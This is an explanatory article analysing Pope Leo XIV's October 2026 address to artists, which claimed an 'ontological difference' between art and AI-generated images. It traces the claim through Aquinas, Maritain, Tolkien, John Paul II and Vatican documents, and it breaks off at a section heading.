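# Pope Leo XIV's claim that art and AI-generated images differ in kind

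## What Leo XIV said to artists in October 2026

Pope Leo XIV, head of the Catholic Church since 2025, said in a short address to artists and curators at the Vatican on 2 October 2026 that a work of art and a picture from an artificial intelligence (AI) system are different kinds of thing. He called the difference "ontological", meaning a difference in what a thing is, and said it comes before any difference in how the works look. AI image generators produce new pictures from a text or image request after training on a large set of existing ones. People disagree about whether such pictures are art, who (if anyone) is their author, and whether the answer depends on anything a viewer can see. Secular philosophers have argued for a view similar to Leo's, and artists who work with AI have argued against it.

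The address is well under a thousand words long, and only three sentences of the official English text deal with AI. Much of the later argument about the address therefore depends on small points of wording.

### The meeting

The Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department responsible for relations with the contemporary art world, organised the meeting under the title "The Art of Possibility: Weaving Together". Leo received the participants in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace. They had worked on the Vatican's pavilions at the Venice Biennale, an international exhibition where countries mount their own shows, and on other Dicastery projects. Giuliano puts their number at about thirty in *Does the Church Need Artists?*, an essay the art platform e-flux published in November.

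The Vatican did not take part in the Venice Biennale until 2013, when its pavilion was on the Book of Genesis, and in 2024 it put its pavilion inside a women's prison on the island of Giudecca, as The Art Newspaper (2026) recounted. The Holy See (2026) announced 24 artists for the 2026 edition, spread over a monastery garden and a second site, all responding to the life and legacy of Hildegard of Bingen, the twelfth-century abbess and composer. Hans Ulrich Obrist and Ben Vickers curated it. Brian Eno and FKA Twigs took part, as Harris (2026) noted in *A modern Tower of Babel?*. Leo's hosts had therefore been recruiting from the wider contemporary art and music world rather than from a circle of devotional painters.

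### The address, in order

Leo XIV (2026), in *To the Artists participating in the Meeting*, began by giving thanks and discussing the prison pavilion. He said the people inside had something to teach the visitors, because a human being has worth simply by existing and is always more than his or her mistakes. This, rather than bringing art into a prison, had been the point of the pavilion. He then discussed the motto of the 2026 pavilion, "The Ear is the Eye of the Soul", and compared art to an antenna that picks up the great questions of the human heart, sometimes a cry and more often a whisper, and lets people hear, see and share them.

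Leo then turned to Saint Augustine, the fourth- and fifth-century theologian whose religious order he belongs to. Augustine wrote that the human heart is restless in its search for truth. Leo said art has the same restlessness "when it is authentic". This is why, he said, the Church has never treated art as mere decoration, but listens to it and learns what people long for and what has hurt them.

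Leo next said that search engines, however powerful, "merely return what already exists" and tend to give people what they already want. He warned that in an age of technology and consumerism, censorship is still a danger but so is homogenization, and that noise can now stop people from listening just as surely as imposed silence can. He called art "a different kind of 'search engine'", one that works by inquiry rather than indexing and keeps looking for what connects the facts. He told the artists that their work is a form of cultural and spiritual renewal when it resists homogenization and makes people stop.

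This passage describes search engines, though it is easily read as a description of image generators and may have been meant to lead into one. An image generator produces a new picture rather than retrieving pages that someone has already written, as a search engine does. Leo used different words when he came to generators.

Leo quoted Paul VI, who told artists at a Mass in May 1964: "We need you." He repeated the phrase as his own and gave a new reason for it, saying that in an age of AI, people urgently need to tell human art from what machines produce. "There is an ontological difference — even before an ...", he said, between art and the output of a machine, which works by "statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others". He said algorithms lack "the spark of the human". Authentic culture and art preserve that spark, he added, quoting paragraph 122 of *Magnifica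 Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) of May 2026.

He closed by proposing a renewed alliance between the Church, artists and cultural institutions "for safeguarding what is human".

### Three wordings

The Vatican also published the speech in Italian, as *Artisti partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dal Dicastero per la Cultura e l'Educazione* (Leo XIV, 2026), and Leo posted a condensed version on X the same day. Scribner quoted the post in *Algorithms lack the spark* (2026), a report for the news site Axios. The three versions agree in substance but differ in some of the most important words.

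| | English speech | Post on X | Italian speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| What algorithms lack | "the spark of the human" | "the spark of humanity" | "la scintilla dell'umano" (the spark of the human) |
| Whose pictures the machine starts from | "images created by others" | "images created by others" | "immagini altrui" (other people's images) |
| What the alliance is for | "safeguarding what is human" | "to safeguard our humanity" | "custodire l'umano" (to guard the human) |

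"Humanity" in English can mean kindness, the human race, or the quality of being human. "The human" is stiffer, but it is closer to the Italian and refers to whatever makes a being human. A reader who knows only the post could take Leo to mean that algorithms are cold, which is a weaker and more familiar complaint than the one in the speech.

*Altrui* means only that the pictures belong to or come from other people, which makes it easier to read the Italian as a complaint about ownership. The English translation adds that those people created the pictures, so it more readily suggests a contrast between people who create and a machine that calculates. Leo did not develop either idea, and he did not accuse anyone of theft.

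The English text has "authentic culture and art", but the Italian makes authenticity an explicit condition, saying that culture and art guard the spark *quando sono autentiche*, when they are authentic. Leo had already attached the same condition to Augustine's restlessness. So he did not claim that everything a human being paints or films has the spark. Human work can lack it too, perhaps because it is formulaic, cynical or made only to sell, though Leo gave no test for this.

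Leo first asked his listeners to distinguish "human art" from the products of machines, which might leave room for other kinds of art. In the next sentence he dropped the adjective and contrasted machine output with art as such. He never explicitly said that AI images are not art, but that is the natural reading of the second sentence.

### A difference in what a thing is

An "ontological" difference here is a difference in what a thing is, and the term is unrelated to the "ontological argument" for God's existence. Suppose a forger prints a twenty-euro note that no cashier or scanner can tell from a real one. There is no aesthetic difference between the two notes, meaning that they look and feel the same. The forged note is still not money, because whether a note is genuine depends on where it came from.

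Leo put the ontological difference "before" the aesthetic one, which makes his claim independent of how good AI-generated images look. The claim would be unaffected if image generators improved until nobody could pick out their work, so the common rebuttal that viewers often cannot tell the difference does not refute it. For the same reason, Leo cannot support the claim merely by pointing to ugly or clichéd AI images, since those show only an aesthetic difference. He did not deny that there is also an aesthetic difference, and "even before" suggests that he thinks there is one.

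The banknote comparison, which is not Leo's, is imperfect because a banknote is money by convention. A central bank issued it and people accept the arrangement, which they could change. Someone who doubts Leo can accept the comparison and reply that "art" is also a label people apply by agreement, and that they may yet decide to apply it to what machines make. Leo's talk of a spark suggests that he means something firmer than a convention, but the speech does not argue for it.

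Leo addressed whether AI-generated pictures are art. Debates about such pictures tend to mix up this question with two others: whether they are good, and whether it is permissible to make or use them. An amateur's clumsy watercolour is art even though it is not good, while a generated poster might delight everyone who sees it and still, on Leo's view, not be art. A parish that prints a generated picture on its newsletter may be doing nothing wrong, whether or not the picture is good or counts as art. Leo implied a little about quality but laid down nothing about permission: he banned no tool, told no artist to stop using one and gave no rule for churches.

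Leo also did not discuss artists who use AI. He contrasted art with what "a machine can generate." A painter might generate two hundred pictures, throw out all but one, and rework that one by hand for a month. The result does not fit neatly into either category, and both Leo's defenders and the defenders of AI art have to extend his words to cover it.

### How much authority the address carries

Popes teach in documents of unequal weight. *Magnifica Humanitas* is a 43,000-word encyclical, and Harris and The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, a reader's guide from a Catholic news site, describe it as Leo's first major teaching document. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. The October address is a talk to a visiting group, and the Vatican lists it under "Speeches" on its website. The Second Vatican Council, in its 1964 constitution *Lumen Gentium*, told Catholics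 to gauge a pope's intention from the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats a teaching, and his manner of speaking.

By that measure, the parts of the passage on machines differ in authority. The line about authentic art preserving the spark comes from the encyclical and carries its authority, though it appears there in a passage on human finitude, not in a theory of image generators. Leo cites no source for the sentence about an ontological difference, so it has the authority of the speech and a post on X. It deserves serious consideration from Catholics because it is their pope's view, but Leo was not defining a doctrine, and a Catholic philosopher could dispute the sentence without rejecting one.

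### How the press reported it

Church and Catholic outlets mostly led with the artists. Catholic Culture headlined *Pope Leo* with the Church's need for artists in the AI age, and quoted the ontological sentence without the line on the spark. InfoVaticana's *El Papa pide una alianza entre la Iglesia y los artistas* (2026) led with the alliance between the Church and artists and included a Spanish translation of the whole speech. El Catolicismo, the newspaper of the archdiocese of Bogotá, headlined *El Papa a los artistas* with the claim that art guards the spark. This is close to what Leo said, but it omits his condition that the art be authentic.

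Secular headlines strayed further from the text. Axios wrote that Leo called on the Church "to ally with artists against AI", and in a second version of the headline that he wanted both to "fight back". Leo proposed an alliance for a purpose and named no opponent. *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI* (Lee, 2026), in the art magazine Hyperallergic, also placed the speech amid threats of "censorship and homogenization under AI". Leo had blamed homogenization on an age of technology and consumerism, in the passage on search engines, before he mentioned AI. Tom's Guide's *'Algorithms lack the spark of humanity'* strayed furthest, with a headline that described the pope as continuing an "anti-AI stance" and denouncing AI-generated "art", with scare quotes around "art". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Pope Leo urges church to draw line between art, AI* (2026) was closer, since Leo did ask for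 a distinction.

The headlines had some basis in Leo's earlier statements. In the encyclical he had called for AI to be "disarmed", and in late September, as Scribner reported, he had warned of a "paradise of machines" taking over daily life. But those warnings were about power and dependence, and the headline writers read them into a speech about what art is. "Anti-AI" is also hard to reconcile with the Vatican's own conduct. In November 2024, under Pope Francis, it launched an AI-generated version of St Peter's Basilica that it had developed with Microsoft, as Harris reported at the time.

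### The alliance in practice

Leo attached no fund, commission or programme to the alliance. He came closest to a practical point when he repeated a line from his speech at UNESCO a week earlier. In the English version, the line is that nobody can promote culture without improving the lives of those who work in it, which sounds like a remark about artists' livelihoods. The Italian version is broader and is about promoting the life of man and woman, the protagonists of culture.

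Giuliano was wary of the invitation. When Paul VI told artists that the Church needed them, he admitted that it had imposed styles on them, but he was also uneasy about art that seemed to threaten the integrity of the human. On her reading, artists might renew the language of faith without necessarily being free to challenge the Church's idea of what a human being is. An alliance to safeguard "what is human" raises the same worry, because the partners may disagree about what that is.

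The most concrete step, the Dicastery's Catholic Universities Art Triennial, was already under way when Leo spoke. It runs through 2026 and 2027, and the Holy See's *ARTCUT/ Catholic Universities Triennal* describes it as a joint project of universities, artists, curators and cultural institutions. The first edition is titled "Exercises in Empathy". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial*, more than 100 artists were to show at Catholic universities in seven countries, starting in Rio de Janeiro on 27 August 2026 and ending in Venice in 2027. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the Dicastery, presented the triennial as a response to a time when people delegate even emotional processes to algorithms. The artists include the photographers William Eggleston and Lisa Elmaleh and the video artist Korakrit Arunanondchai,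 all of whom use machines to make their work. The Dicastery evidently accepts art made with machines, so Leo's distinction between art and AI-generated images must rest on something else.

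## The Catholic account of human creativity behind the claim

Leo did not explain in October what a human being puts into a work that a machine cannot. Catholic theologians have written a good deal about this, starting from Genesis 1:27, where God creates human beings in his own image. They call this teaching the image of God (*imago Dei*), and have long located the likeness partly in human intelligence, and so in the ability to make things. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whose philosophy still underlies much Catholic teaching, explained what the likeness consists of and its limits. He wrote nothing about machines that make pictures, so applying his account to AI requires extending it.

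### Creating and making

For Aquinas, to create in the strict sense is to make something from nothing. He discusses this in a question of his theology textbook, the *Summa Theologiae*, available in English on New Advent as *The mode of emanation of things from the first principle*. A craftsman, he wrote, works with wood or brass that nature has already supplied, while God creates without any existing material. He argued that only God can create, because being itself is the most universal effect and so can come only from the most universal cause, which is God.

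Some earlier thinkers had allowed that a creature could create. The Persian philosopher Avicenna held that the first being God created went on to create another. Peter Lombard, who wrote the standard theology textbook of the Middle Ages, thought God could lend a creature the power to create on his behalf. Aquinas rejected even this lent power. He argued that a tool must contribute something of its own, as a saw does by cutting when a carpenter makes a bench, and that it needs material to work on. Creation starts with no material, so a creature acting as God's tool would have nothing to do.

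On Aquinas's account, a sculptor does not make even the shape of a statue out of nothing. The shape might seem to be an exception, since the bronze did not have it before. Aquinas answered a version of this objection by saying that a form does not come into existence by itself. The shaped bronze comes into existence, and it is made from bronze that was already there.

By this standard, no painter has ever created anything, because painters rearrange pigment and draw on memories of other people's pictures. So even if an image generator only reworks what already exists, that alone does not distinguish its output from a painting.

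Aquinas held that human makers resemble God in how they make things. A craftsman works through a "word", meaning an idea of the thing conceived in the mind, and through the love of the will. God similarly made the world through his Word and his Love, which Christians identify with the Son and the Holy Spirit. Aquinas also distinguished an image from a trace. Smoke is a trace of fire because it comes from fire but lacks its form, while a statue of Mercury is an image because it has the form of what it represents. Everything that exists carries a trace of God, but only creatures with intellect and will are images of him, because only they conceive ideas and love.

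A generated picture would carry at least a trace of God, as a pebble does. Some theologians think this allows machine output to be taken seriously. *Thomas Aquinas, Artificial Intelligence, and AI-Generated Music* (Tang, 2025) draws on Aquinas's ideas of analogy and participation, which concern how created things resemble God and share in what he has. It uses them to reconsider whether AI-generated music can have spiritual significance for listeners. The music could have that significance without the machine being an artist, just as people find spiritual significance in sunsets.

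### Art as something in the maker

Aquinas defined art as "the right reason about certain works to be made" in another part of the *Summa*, *Whether the intellectual habit, art, is a virtue*, which the Christian Classics Ethereal Library (CCEL) publishes online. He used the word for far more than fine art, and in a loose sense even for constructing a logical argument or a good speech. He meant a settled ability in the maker's mind, whereas people now usually mean the objects on a gallery wall. On this definition, a statue is a work of art because it comes from that ability, and a machine could have the ability only if it had reason.

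The same passage is less helpful to people who defend human art by pointing to the sincerity or suffering behind it. Aquinas said that a craftsman deserves praise for the quality of the work, not for the will with which he does it. A proof is just as sound whether the geometer is cheerful or furious, and the same goes for a carpenter's bench. Making good use of an art requires moral virtue, but that is a separate matter. Aquinas therefore gives no reason to rate a well-composed poster lower because a machine generated it, though he does give a reason to deny that the machine possesses an art. This fits Leo's decision to put the ontological difference ahead of the aesthetic one.

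### What kind of thing a picture is

Aquinas also had a theory of kinds of thing, which complicates a simple reading of Leo's "ontological difference". A substance, such as a dog or a tree, exists in its own right. An accident is a way that a substance happens to be, as when a dog is black. In *On the Principles of Nature*, Aquinas used the example of a bronze statue. The bronze was already complete as bronze before the sculptor shaped it, and its existence does not depend on its new shape, so the shape is an accidental form. He concluded that "all artificial forms are accidental", because art works only on what nature has already completed.

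Most specialists take this to mean that no artefact is a substance, according to *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts* (Marmodoro and Page, 2016). Marmodoro and Page themselves explain this by saying that an artefact gets its identity partly from its material. A table depends partly on its wood for being the one thing it is, whereas a dog is one thing because it is a dog. Some scholars disagree about the general rule. Michael Rota points to a passage where Aquinas allowed that art can produce frogs and snakes, which are substances, by using natural powers. Eleonore Stump raises styrofoam as a difficult case, because people designed it but it in some ways resembles water more than an axe. These exceptions do not apply to pictures, because nobody thinks that painting a portrait creates a new natural substance.

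A painting is pigment on canvas and a generated print is ink on paper. On Aquinas's theory, both are artefacts with accidental forms, and neither belongs to a higher order of being than the other. Any difference in kind between them has to come from their causes, of which Aquinas recognised four. A bronze statue's matter (the bronze) and form (its shape) are in the statue, while the sculptor and the sculptor's purpose are outside it. Two pictures could therefore match in matter and form and still differ in who made them, what idea the maker was following, or what the maker wanted.

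It is not obvious that a difference outside a thing can change what the thing is. Aquinas wrote that the shape is the reason for calling the bronze a statue, and a sceptic can take this to mean that a second piece of bronze with the same shape is also a statue, however it got that shape. A defender of Leo might reply with Edward Feser's argument, quoted by Marmodoro and Page, that a watch's purpose comes from outside it, since nothing in the metal tends by nature towards telling the time. If so, outside causes help determine what an artefact is in a way they do not for a dog. Feser was explaining why watches and knives are not substances, so applying his argument to art is a further step, but it is the most direct way to argue from Aquinas to Leo's claim.

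Purpose alone would not separate people from machines, however, because Aquinas held that everything that acts aims at some end, including things in nature that know nothing about it. An agent who could have acted otherwise has to recognise the end, but does not have to deliberate over every step. Aquinas borrowed Avicenna's example of a guitar player, who would ruin the tune by stopping to consider each string. Likewise, a painter who works fast and by instinct can know what the picture is for.

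### The carpenter's axe

Aquinas explained how tools work while discussing sacraments such as baptism. Catholics believe that the sacraments cause grace (a share in God's own life), although only God has the power to give it. In CCEL's *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace*, Aquinas reconciled these beliefs by distinguishing a principal cause from an instrument. A principal cause acts by its own power and produces something like itself, as fire makes other things hot. An instrument acts because someone or something else moves it, and the result resembles the mover. When a carpenter makes a couch with an axe, the couch resembles the design in the carpenter's mind, not the axe.

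The axe cuts because it is sharp, and it would cut for anyone. As the instrument of the carpenter's art, it also makes a couch. It can make the couch only by cutting, so its own properties affect the outcome, and a blunt axe would presumably make a worse couch. But however sharp the axe is, the idea of a couch has to come from the carpenter.

By this test, an image generator is an instrument if its picture resembles an idea in the mind of the person using it, and defenders of AI art can use the account to argue this. The test is harder to apply when someone types four words and gets back a detailed landscape they had never imagined. Lyceum Institute's *On the Death of the Artist* (2023) raised the question of who had created a picture that took less than a minute and a fairly simple prompt. A viewer could pick out the influence of various artists in it, some of them almost unknown. Aquinas's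 example has no equivalent of those artists, because an axe carries nothing over from the couches it has helped to make, whereas a generator's output depends on pictures that other people made.

### Maritain on creative intuition

Aquinas describes a carpenter who has the design in mind before picking up the axe, but many artists say they discover what they are making only by making it. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who died in 1973, tried to account for that experience within Aquinas's framework.

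Maritain (1944), in *Poetic Experience*, began with knowledge that does not use concepts. You may know a friend thoroughly because of what you have suffered from him, without giving him a psychological test. Maritain thought artists know the world in a related way. People cannot look directly into their own depths, but when something outside strikes them strongly enough, they can come to know themselves along with it. He called this creative intuition, "an obscure grasping of self and things together". No concept captures what the artist has grasped, so the artist cannot state it and can express it only in a work. Maritain applied this to painters, composers and architects as well as poets.

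The finished work is then a sign of something the artist perceived in the world and, in reverse, of the artist's inner life. Maritain wrote that if it were only an object, it would be "merely servile". The emotion he had in mind is a way of perceiving, which he described as "permeated with intelligence", and he said he hated the idea that art should transmit feelings. He also thought that much intellectual labour comes between the first intuition and the poem.

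His later book, *Creative Intuition in Art and Poetry* (1953), grew out of six lectures at the National Gallery of Art in Washington. In it, he traced the intuition to intellectual activity that precedes concepts and takes place below consciousness. One of his examples is from W. B. Yeats: "The winds that awakened the stars / Are blowing through my blood." A poet comparing two familiar things would have written "just as" and "so". On Maritain's reading, Yeats had only one familiar thing, the wind, and used it to grasp an exaltation that he never names.

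If Maritain was right, a system with no self to discover cannot have a creative intuition, however striking its metaphors. But the intuition is hidden from others, and largely from the artist too, so nobody can tell from a canvas whether an intuition came first. Maritain relied heavily on the testimony of poets and painters, including Cézanne's outburst that people had to leave him alone when he meditated. His account would also exclude much competent human illustration, as Leo's condition that art be authentic seems to.

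### Tolkien on sub-creation

J. R. R. Tolkien, the Catholic author of *The Lord of the Rings*, called the writer of fantasy a "sub-creator". Christian History Institute's *We still make by the law in which we were made* explains that a sub-creator makes a secondary world that draws on the primary one God made and is consistent on its own terms. In a passage from his essay "On Fairy-Stories", quoted in The Marginalian (2026), Tolkien wrote that a storyteller can put silver leaves on trees, golden fleeces on rams and hot fire in the belly of a cold worm (a dragon). He said that in such fantasy "new form is made" and "Man becomes a sub-creator".

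All of these inventions combine things that the primary world already contains. That did not bother Tolkien, but it means that novelty cannot distinguish the sub-creator from an image generator, which can produce a silver-leaved wood in seconds. Tolkien held that people have a right to fantasy because a Maker made them in his own likeness, and that they therefore make things "in our measure and in our derivative mode" (quoted in Mosley, *Creativity as Deifying*, 2014).

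If creatures may make things because their maker made them in his likeness, perhaps people could pass that right on to a machine built in their own likeness. A Catholic might answer, drawing on Aquinas's distinction between an image and a trace, that the likeness that matters consists in intellect and will, so the machine would need both. Anyone who uses Tolkien to argue against AI art therefore also needs to show that machines do not think.

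### John Paul II's two sparks

John Paul II (1999), in *Letter of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to Artists*, restated the difference between creating and making. A creator brings something out of nothing, which only God can do, while a craftsman gives form and meaning to something that already exists. He illustrated the difference with two words from Polish, his first language: *stwórca* (creator) and *twórca* (craftsman).

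The letter uses "spark" in two senses. In its first section, God gives human artists "a spark of his own surpassing wisdom" and invites them to share in his creative power, though John Paul adds that the distance between Creator and creature remains infinite. In the third section, the "divine spark" is the artistic vocation itself, which a poet, sculptor or actor has a duty to develop for the good of others.

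Catholics who knew the letter may have heard an echo of it in Leo's "spark of the human", but the two popes made different points. John Paul's spark comes from God, and in the second sense only some people have it. He wrote that not everyone is called to be an artist in the specific sense, although everyone has the task of crafting his or her own life. Leo's phrase has no such limit. If he meant artistic talent, it would be hard to explain why an untalented person's holiday sketch counts as art and a polished generated picture does not.

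John Paul came close to Maritain when he said that works of art "speak of their authors" and reveal what those authors are. He also said that artists should not be motivated by empty glory, cheap popularity or the calculation of profit. Leo said less in October about what might make art inauthentic. But John Paul was advising artists on how to work, and he did not suggest that a painting done for money is not a painting.

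### *Antiqua et Nova* on human and artificial intelligence

Unlike these authors, the Vatican had to deal with machines that could produce a convincing picture on request when it published *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. Two Vatican departments issued the note under Pope Francis, including the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which hosted Leo's meeting with artists the following year. The note repeats that human creativity comes from God. It also concedes that AI can train on the results of that creativity and then generate new "artifacts" (the note's own quotation marks) with a speed and skill that often match or surpass what people can do, including images "indistinguishable from human compositions". The Vatican had therefore already given up any argument that depends on AI pictures looking worse.

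The note denies that equal performance is evidence of equal intelligence. It argues that when people call an AI system intelligent, they mean that it performs certain functions well. It cites the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, however the machine produces it. In the note's account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, and works together with emotion, creativity and moral and religious sensibility. One of its examples is an artisan who sees in inert matter a form that others cannot recognise, and brings it out through insight and practical skill. On this view, AI can perform tasks but cannot think. The note concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. An argument from Tolkien would need the same premise.

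The note's reasons mostly concern bodies and personal histories. Human beings come to understand things through sensation, emotion and life with other people, and the note mentions how much they can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. AI has no body and learns from large datasets, which include records of what people have experienced. A sceptic could accept this account of human understanding and still doubt that it is the only way to understand things. The note's wording also varies in strength. It says that AI's logical and mathematical framework imposes "inherent limitations", but also that AI "cannot currently replicate" moral discernment, which leaves open the possibility that it could later.

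The Vatican's note has a stronger theological basis for its claims about human worth. It holds that a person's dignity comes from being created in God's image and does not depend on any skill, so someone who is unconscious keeps all of it. By the same reasoning, a machine that drew better than every living artist would be no closer to being an image of God. Extending this argument from persons to pictures requires the further premise that a work's nature depends on who or what made it, which the note does not state.

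## The Pope's argument step by step

Leo has never set out his case about art and AI in a single text. In *Pope Leo builds Church's case that an A.I. output is not art*, an article for the art news site Urgent Matter, Schrader (2026) read the October sentence as the short form of an argument that Leo had been developing since January, first in a message on communications and then in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Two other addresses are also relevant, one to film-makers in November 2025 and one to museum directors eight days after the October speech. Together, these texts supply most of an argument. They mainly lack the premise that a work's nature depends partly on who or what made it, which the Vatican's 2025 note also left out.

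### Leo's other texts on art and AI

In *Encounter with the World of Cinema* (Leo XIV, 2025), Leo told film-makers that the logic of algorithms tends to repeat what "works", whereas art "opens up what is possible". Most of the address was about other things, including the closure of cinemas, the value of slowness and silence, and the need to face poverty, addiction and forgotten wars on screen. He also said art must engage with "the mystery of frailty". The remark about algorithms describes a tendency that human producers also show when they make sequels. It gives a reason to expect predictable films from software, but not to think those films would differ in kind from films made by people.

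Leo was more direct in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), his message for the World Day of Social Communications, an annual Catholic observance devoted to the media. He warned that AI was taking over the production of texts, music and videos, and could turn people into passive consumers of "unthought thoughts and anonymous products without ownership or love". "Unthought thoughts" comes close to the October claim, since it suggests content that nobody has had in mind. "Anonymous" does less to distinguish AI images from art if it means only that nobody knows the maker's name, because that is also true of most medieval sculpture.

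In the same message, Leo complained that masterpieces are becoming "mere training grounds for machines". He asked for clear labels on AI content and for protection of the authorship of journalists and other creators. But he said the main question was what people can achieve, not what machines can do. He compared handing over one's imagination to a machine with burying one's talents, as a servant does in one of Jesus's parables. That warning is about people who stop making things, so it would hold even if machines produced great art.

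The encyclical gives Leo's fullest account of what machines lack. In paragraph 99, which Schrader quoted, Leo wrote that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not know from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He also wrote that they "do not understand what they produce". He called their learning "a form of statistical adaptation" and contrasted it with how people grow through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity.

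Leo develops the point about mistakes in two later paragraphs, both quoted in Andrew Calis's essay *Making All Things New* in the literary magazine Dappled Things. In paragraph 118, Leo wrote that humanity often flourishes through its limitations and not just in spite of them. In paragraph 128, he wrote that an error in an algorithm is a flaw to correct, while for a person it can be "a catalyst for profound change". A sceptic might answer that errors change a model too, since training adjusts it to make fewer of them. Leo's contrast holds only if someone recognises the mistake as their own, so it relies on paragraph 99.

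Leo came closest to defining art in October 2026, when he spoke to the Bizot Group, an association of museum directors, at its meeting on materiality. In *Partecipanti al Meeting dei Direttori dei Musei di tutto il mondo* (Leo XIV, 2026), he described matter as a gift that the artist shapes to fit an idea and express an intuition, then passes on as a gift to others. Catholic Culture's *Art is an imitation of God's work, Pope tells museum directors* gives his central phrase in English, that people make art "in imitation of God's work" when they shape matter and give it a transcendent meaning. He did not mention AI, but his description requires someone to have the idea and someone else to receive the result.

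### The argument in six steps

The steps below are one way to combine the texts into a single argument. Leo stated the steps marked "Leo" in nearly these words. He did not state the steps marked "supplied", but the argument depends on them.

1. Authentic art comes from a restless search for truth, and it engages with human frailty. (Leo, in the October and cinema addresses.)
2. AI systems have no experiences and do not understand what they produce. (Leo, in paragraph 99.)
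3. Only someone who has experiences can search for truth in this way. (Supplied.)
4. A machine's picture therefore comes from no search of the machine's own, but from statistical calculation based on images that other people created. (The second half is Leo's, from the October address. The first half follows from steps 2 and 3.)
5. Whether a work comes from such a search is part of what the work is, and not just a fact about its history. (Supplied.)
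6. There is therefore an ontological difference between art and what a machine generates. (Leo, in the October address.)

Few Catholics would object to the third step, which is close to what Leo wrote about learning. The fifth is much easier to dispute, because someone could agree with everything Leo said about machines and still hold that a picture is art because of how it looks, whatever produced it. Leo assumed that this view is wrong when he claimed that the ontological difference comes "even before" the aesthetic one, but he gave no argument against it.

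Some press coverage made the encyclical's case about art look more complete than it is. According to the summary above *Vatican Exhibition Series Centers "Fundamentally Human" Art Over AI* (Nayyar, 2026), a report on the Catholic universities' art triennial, Leo's message was that AI lacks the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" necessary to create art. The quoted words are from paragraph 99, where Leo described this perspective as the one "through which human beings grow in wisdom" and was not discussing art. After the October speech, it is reasonable to think he would accept extending the point to art, but he did not do so in the encyclical.

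### "This spark" in paragraph 122

In October, Leo quoted only the first part of a sentence from paragraph 122. The full sentence is "Authentic culture and art preserve this spark, resisting the normalization of evil." "This spark" refers back to the preceding lines, which are not about image generators.

Paragraph 122 of *Magnifica Humanitas* comes under a heading on "the limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person". The preceding heading is on transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to overcome human limits through technology or to move beyond the human altogether. Leo answered that accepting their finitude opens people to God and to one another. He then discussed human dignity and seeing injustice as a scandal before writing of "this spark". The phrase most naturally refers to the ability to recognise another person's worth and to be shocked when someone violates it.

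His three examples fit that reading. According to Schrader's report, Leo heard a longing for unity in Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. He took Picasso's *Guernica* as a protest against treating people as less than human, and *Schindler's List*, a film about the Holocaust, as a warning against forgetting the past. He credited all three works with "an almost prophetic significance", and two of them are about mass killing. A still life, however well painted, would be an odd fourth example. Leo also wrote that art *preserves* the spark, which suggests that art keeps people from getting used to evil. This describes art's effect on its audience rather than something artists put into their work.

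When Leo XIV quoted the line to the artists, he added a clause before it saying that algorithms lack "the spark of the human", and he left out the words about evil and all three examples. In the encyclical, the spark was a moral sensitivity that some art keeps alive, but in the speech it meant whatever human beings have that algorithms do not.

The wider use has some support elsewhere in the encyclical. If AI systems do not know from within what responsibility means, they cannot be shocked by injustice either, so they also lack the spark in the narrower sense. In paragraph 233, Leo also denied that any computational system can create a conscience. His remarks on the prison pavilion show that he still had human weakness in mind in October. In his German commentary *Wo der Mensch nicht berechenbar ist* ("Where the human being cannot be calculated", 2026), Armin Schwibach took those remarks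 to mean that art in the prison had touched a reality that cannot be reduced to achievement, social status or freedom from faults.

The change still creates a difficulty. A generated picture of a bombed town might shame people into caring about the war there. It would then help to preserve the spark in the encyclical's sense, even though the algorithm has no spark. Antonio Spadaro (2026), in the magazine *Commonweal*, argued that art can be prophetic only because its maker has "an exposed body and a history". Picasso, however, was living in Paris when German and Italian aircraft bombed Guernica, and learned about the attack from the press. Spadaro's argument works better if being exposed means only that the artist can be appalled by such an attack.

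### Four possible grounds for the difference

Leo's texts suggest four reasons why machine output might differ in kind from art: it derives from other people's work, it has no share in God's creativity, it offers no encounter with a person, and there is nobody behind it who experiences anything. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they lead to different conclusions about particular cases.

Derivation has the most obvious textual support, because the ontological sentence mentions "millions of images created by others". Yet it is a weak basis for a difference in kind. If a photographer trained a generator only on her own pictures, the new images would not derive from other people's work, but nothing Leo has said suggests that he would exempt them from his objection. Human painters also learn from other people's pictures, and Aquinas held that no human maker starts from nothing. Leo's January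 complaint about training grounds is easier to understand as an objection to disrespect for artists and the loss of their livelihoods.

The best support for a difference based on God's creativity is the museum address, which presents art as an imitation of God's work. But Leo did not contrast art with what machines make there. Calis did, writing that human creativity echoes divine creation in a way no machine can replicate, even if a machine can "create" in a materialistic sense. Someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept this basis for the difference.

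Leo has written more about encounter. In January, he called faces and voices the defining elements of every encounter with others, and in the museum address he described the artist as making a gift for other people. Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, applied the idea to churches, warning that leaving sacred art to algorithms risks losing "the personal encounter that sacred art invites". It is not always clear whom the viewer is supposed to encounter. Someone praying in front of an icon is normally thinking of the saint, not the painter, and might do so just as readily in front of a generated image. But if the viewer is supposed to encounter the maker, the maker has to be capable of an encounter.

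Of the four reasons, the texts best support the absence of any experiencing subject. It is the explicit teaching of paragraph 99, and it makes sense of "unthought thoughts". It would also explain much of the appeal of the other three. Without a subject, there is no maker to meet. On Aquinas's account, only beings with intellect and will are images of God. Borrowing from others seems more troubling when the borrower has no experience to add. Leo's case therefore depends heavily on his denial that AI systems have experiences, which some philosophers of mind would not accept as settled.

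The subject can be more than one person. In the cinema address, Leo thanked electricians, prop masters, hairstylists, special effects technicians and more than a dozen other kinds of film worker, and said that a film exists only as a whole that all of them contribute to. No single biography explains such a work. He evidently thinks a film can be art because many people put something into it, some of them by operating machines.

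### Human work without the spark

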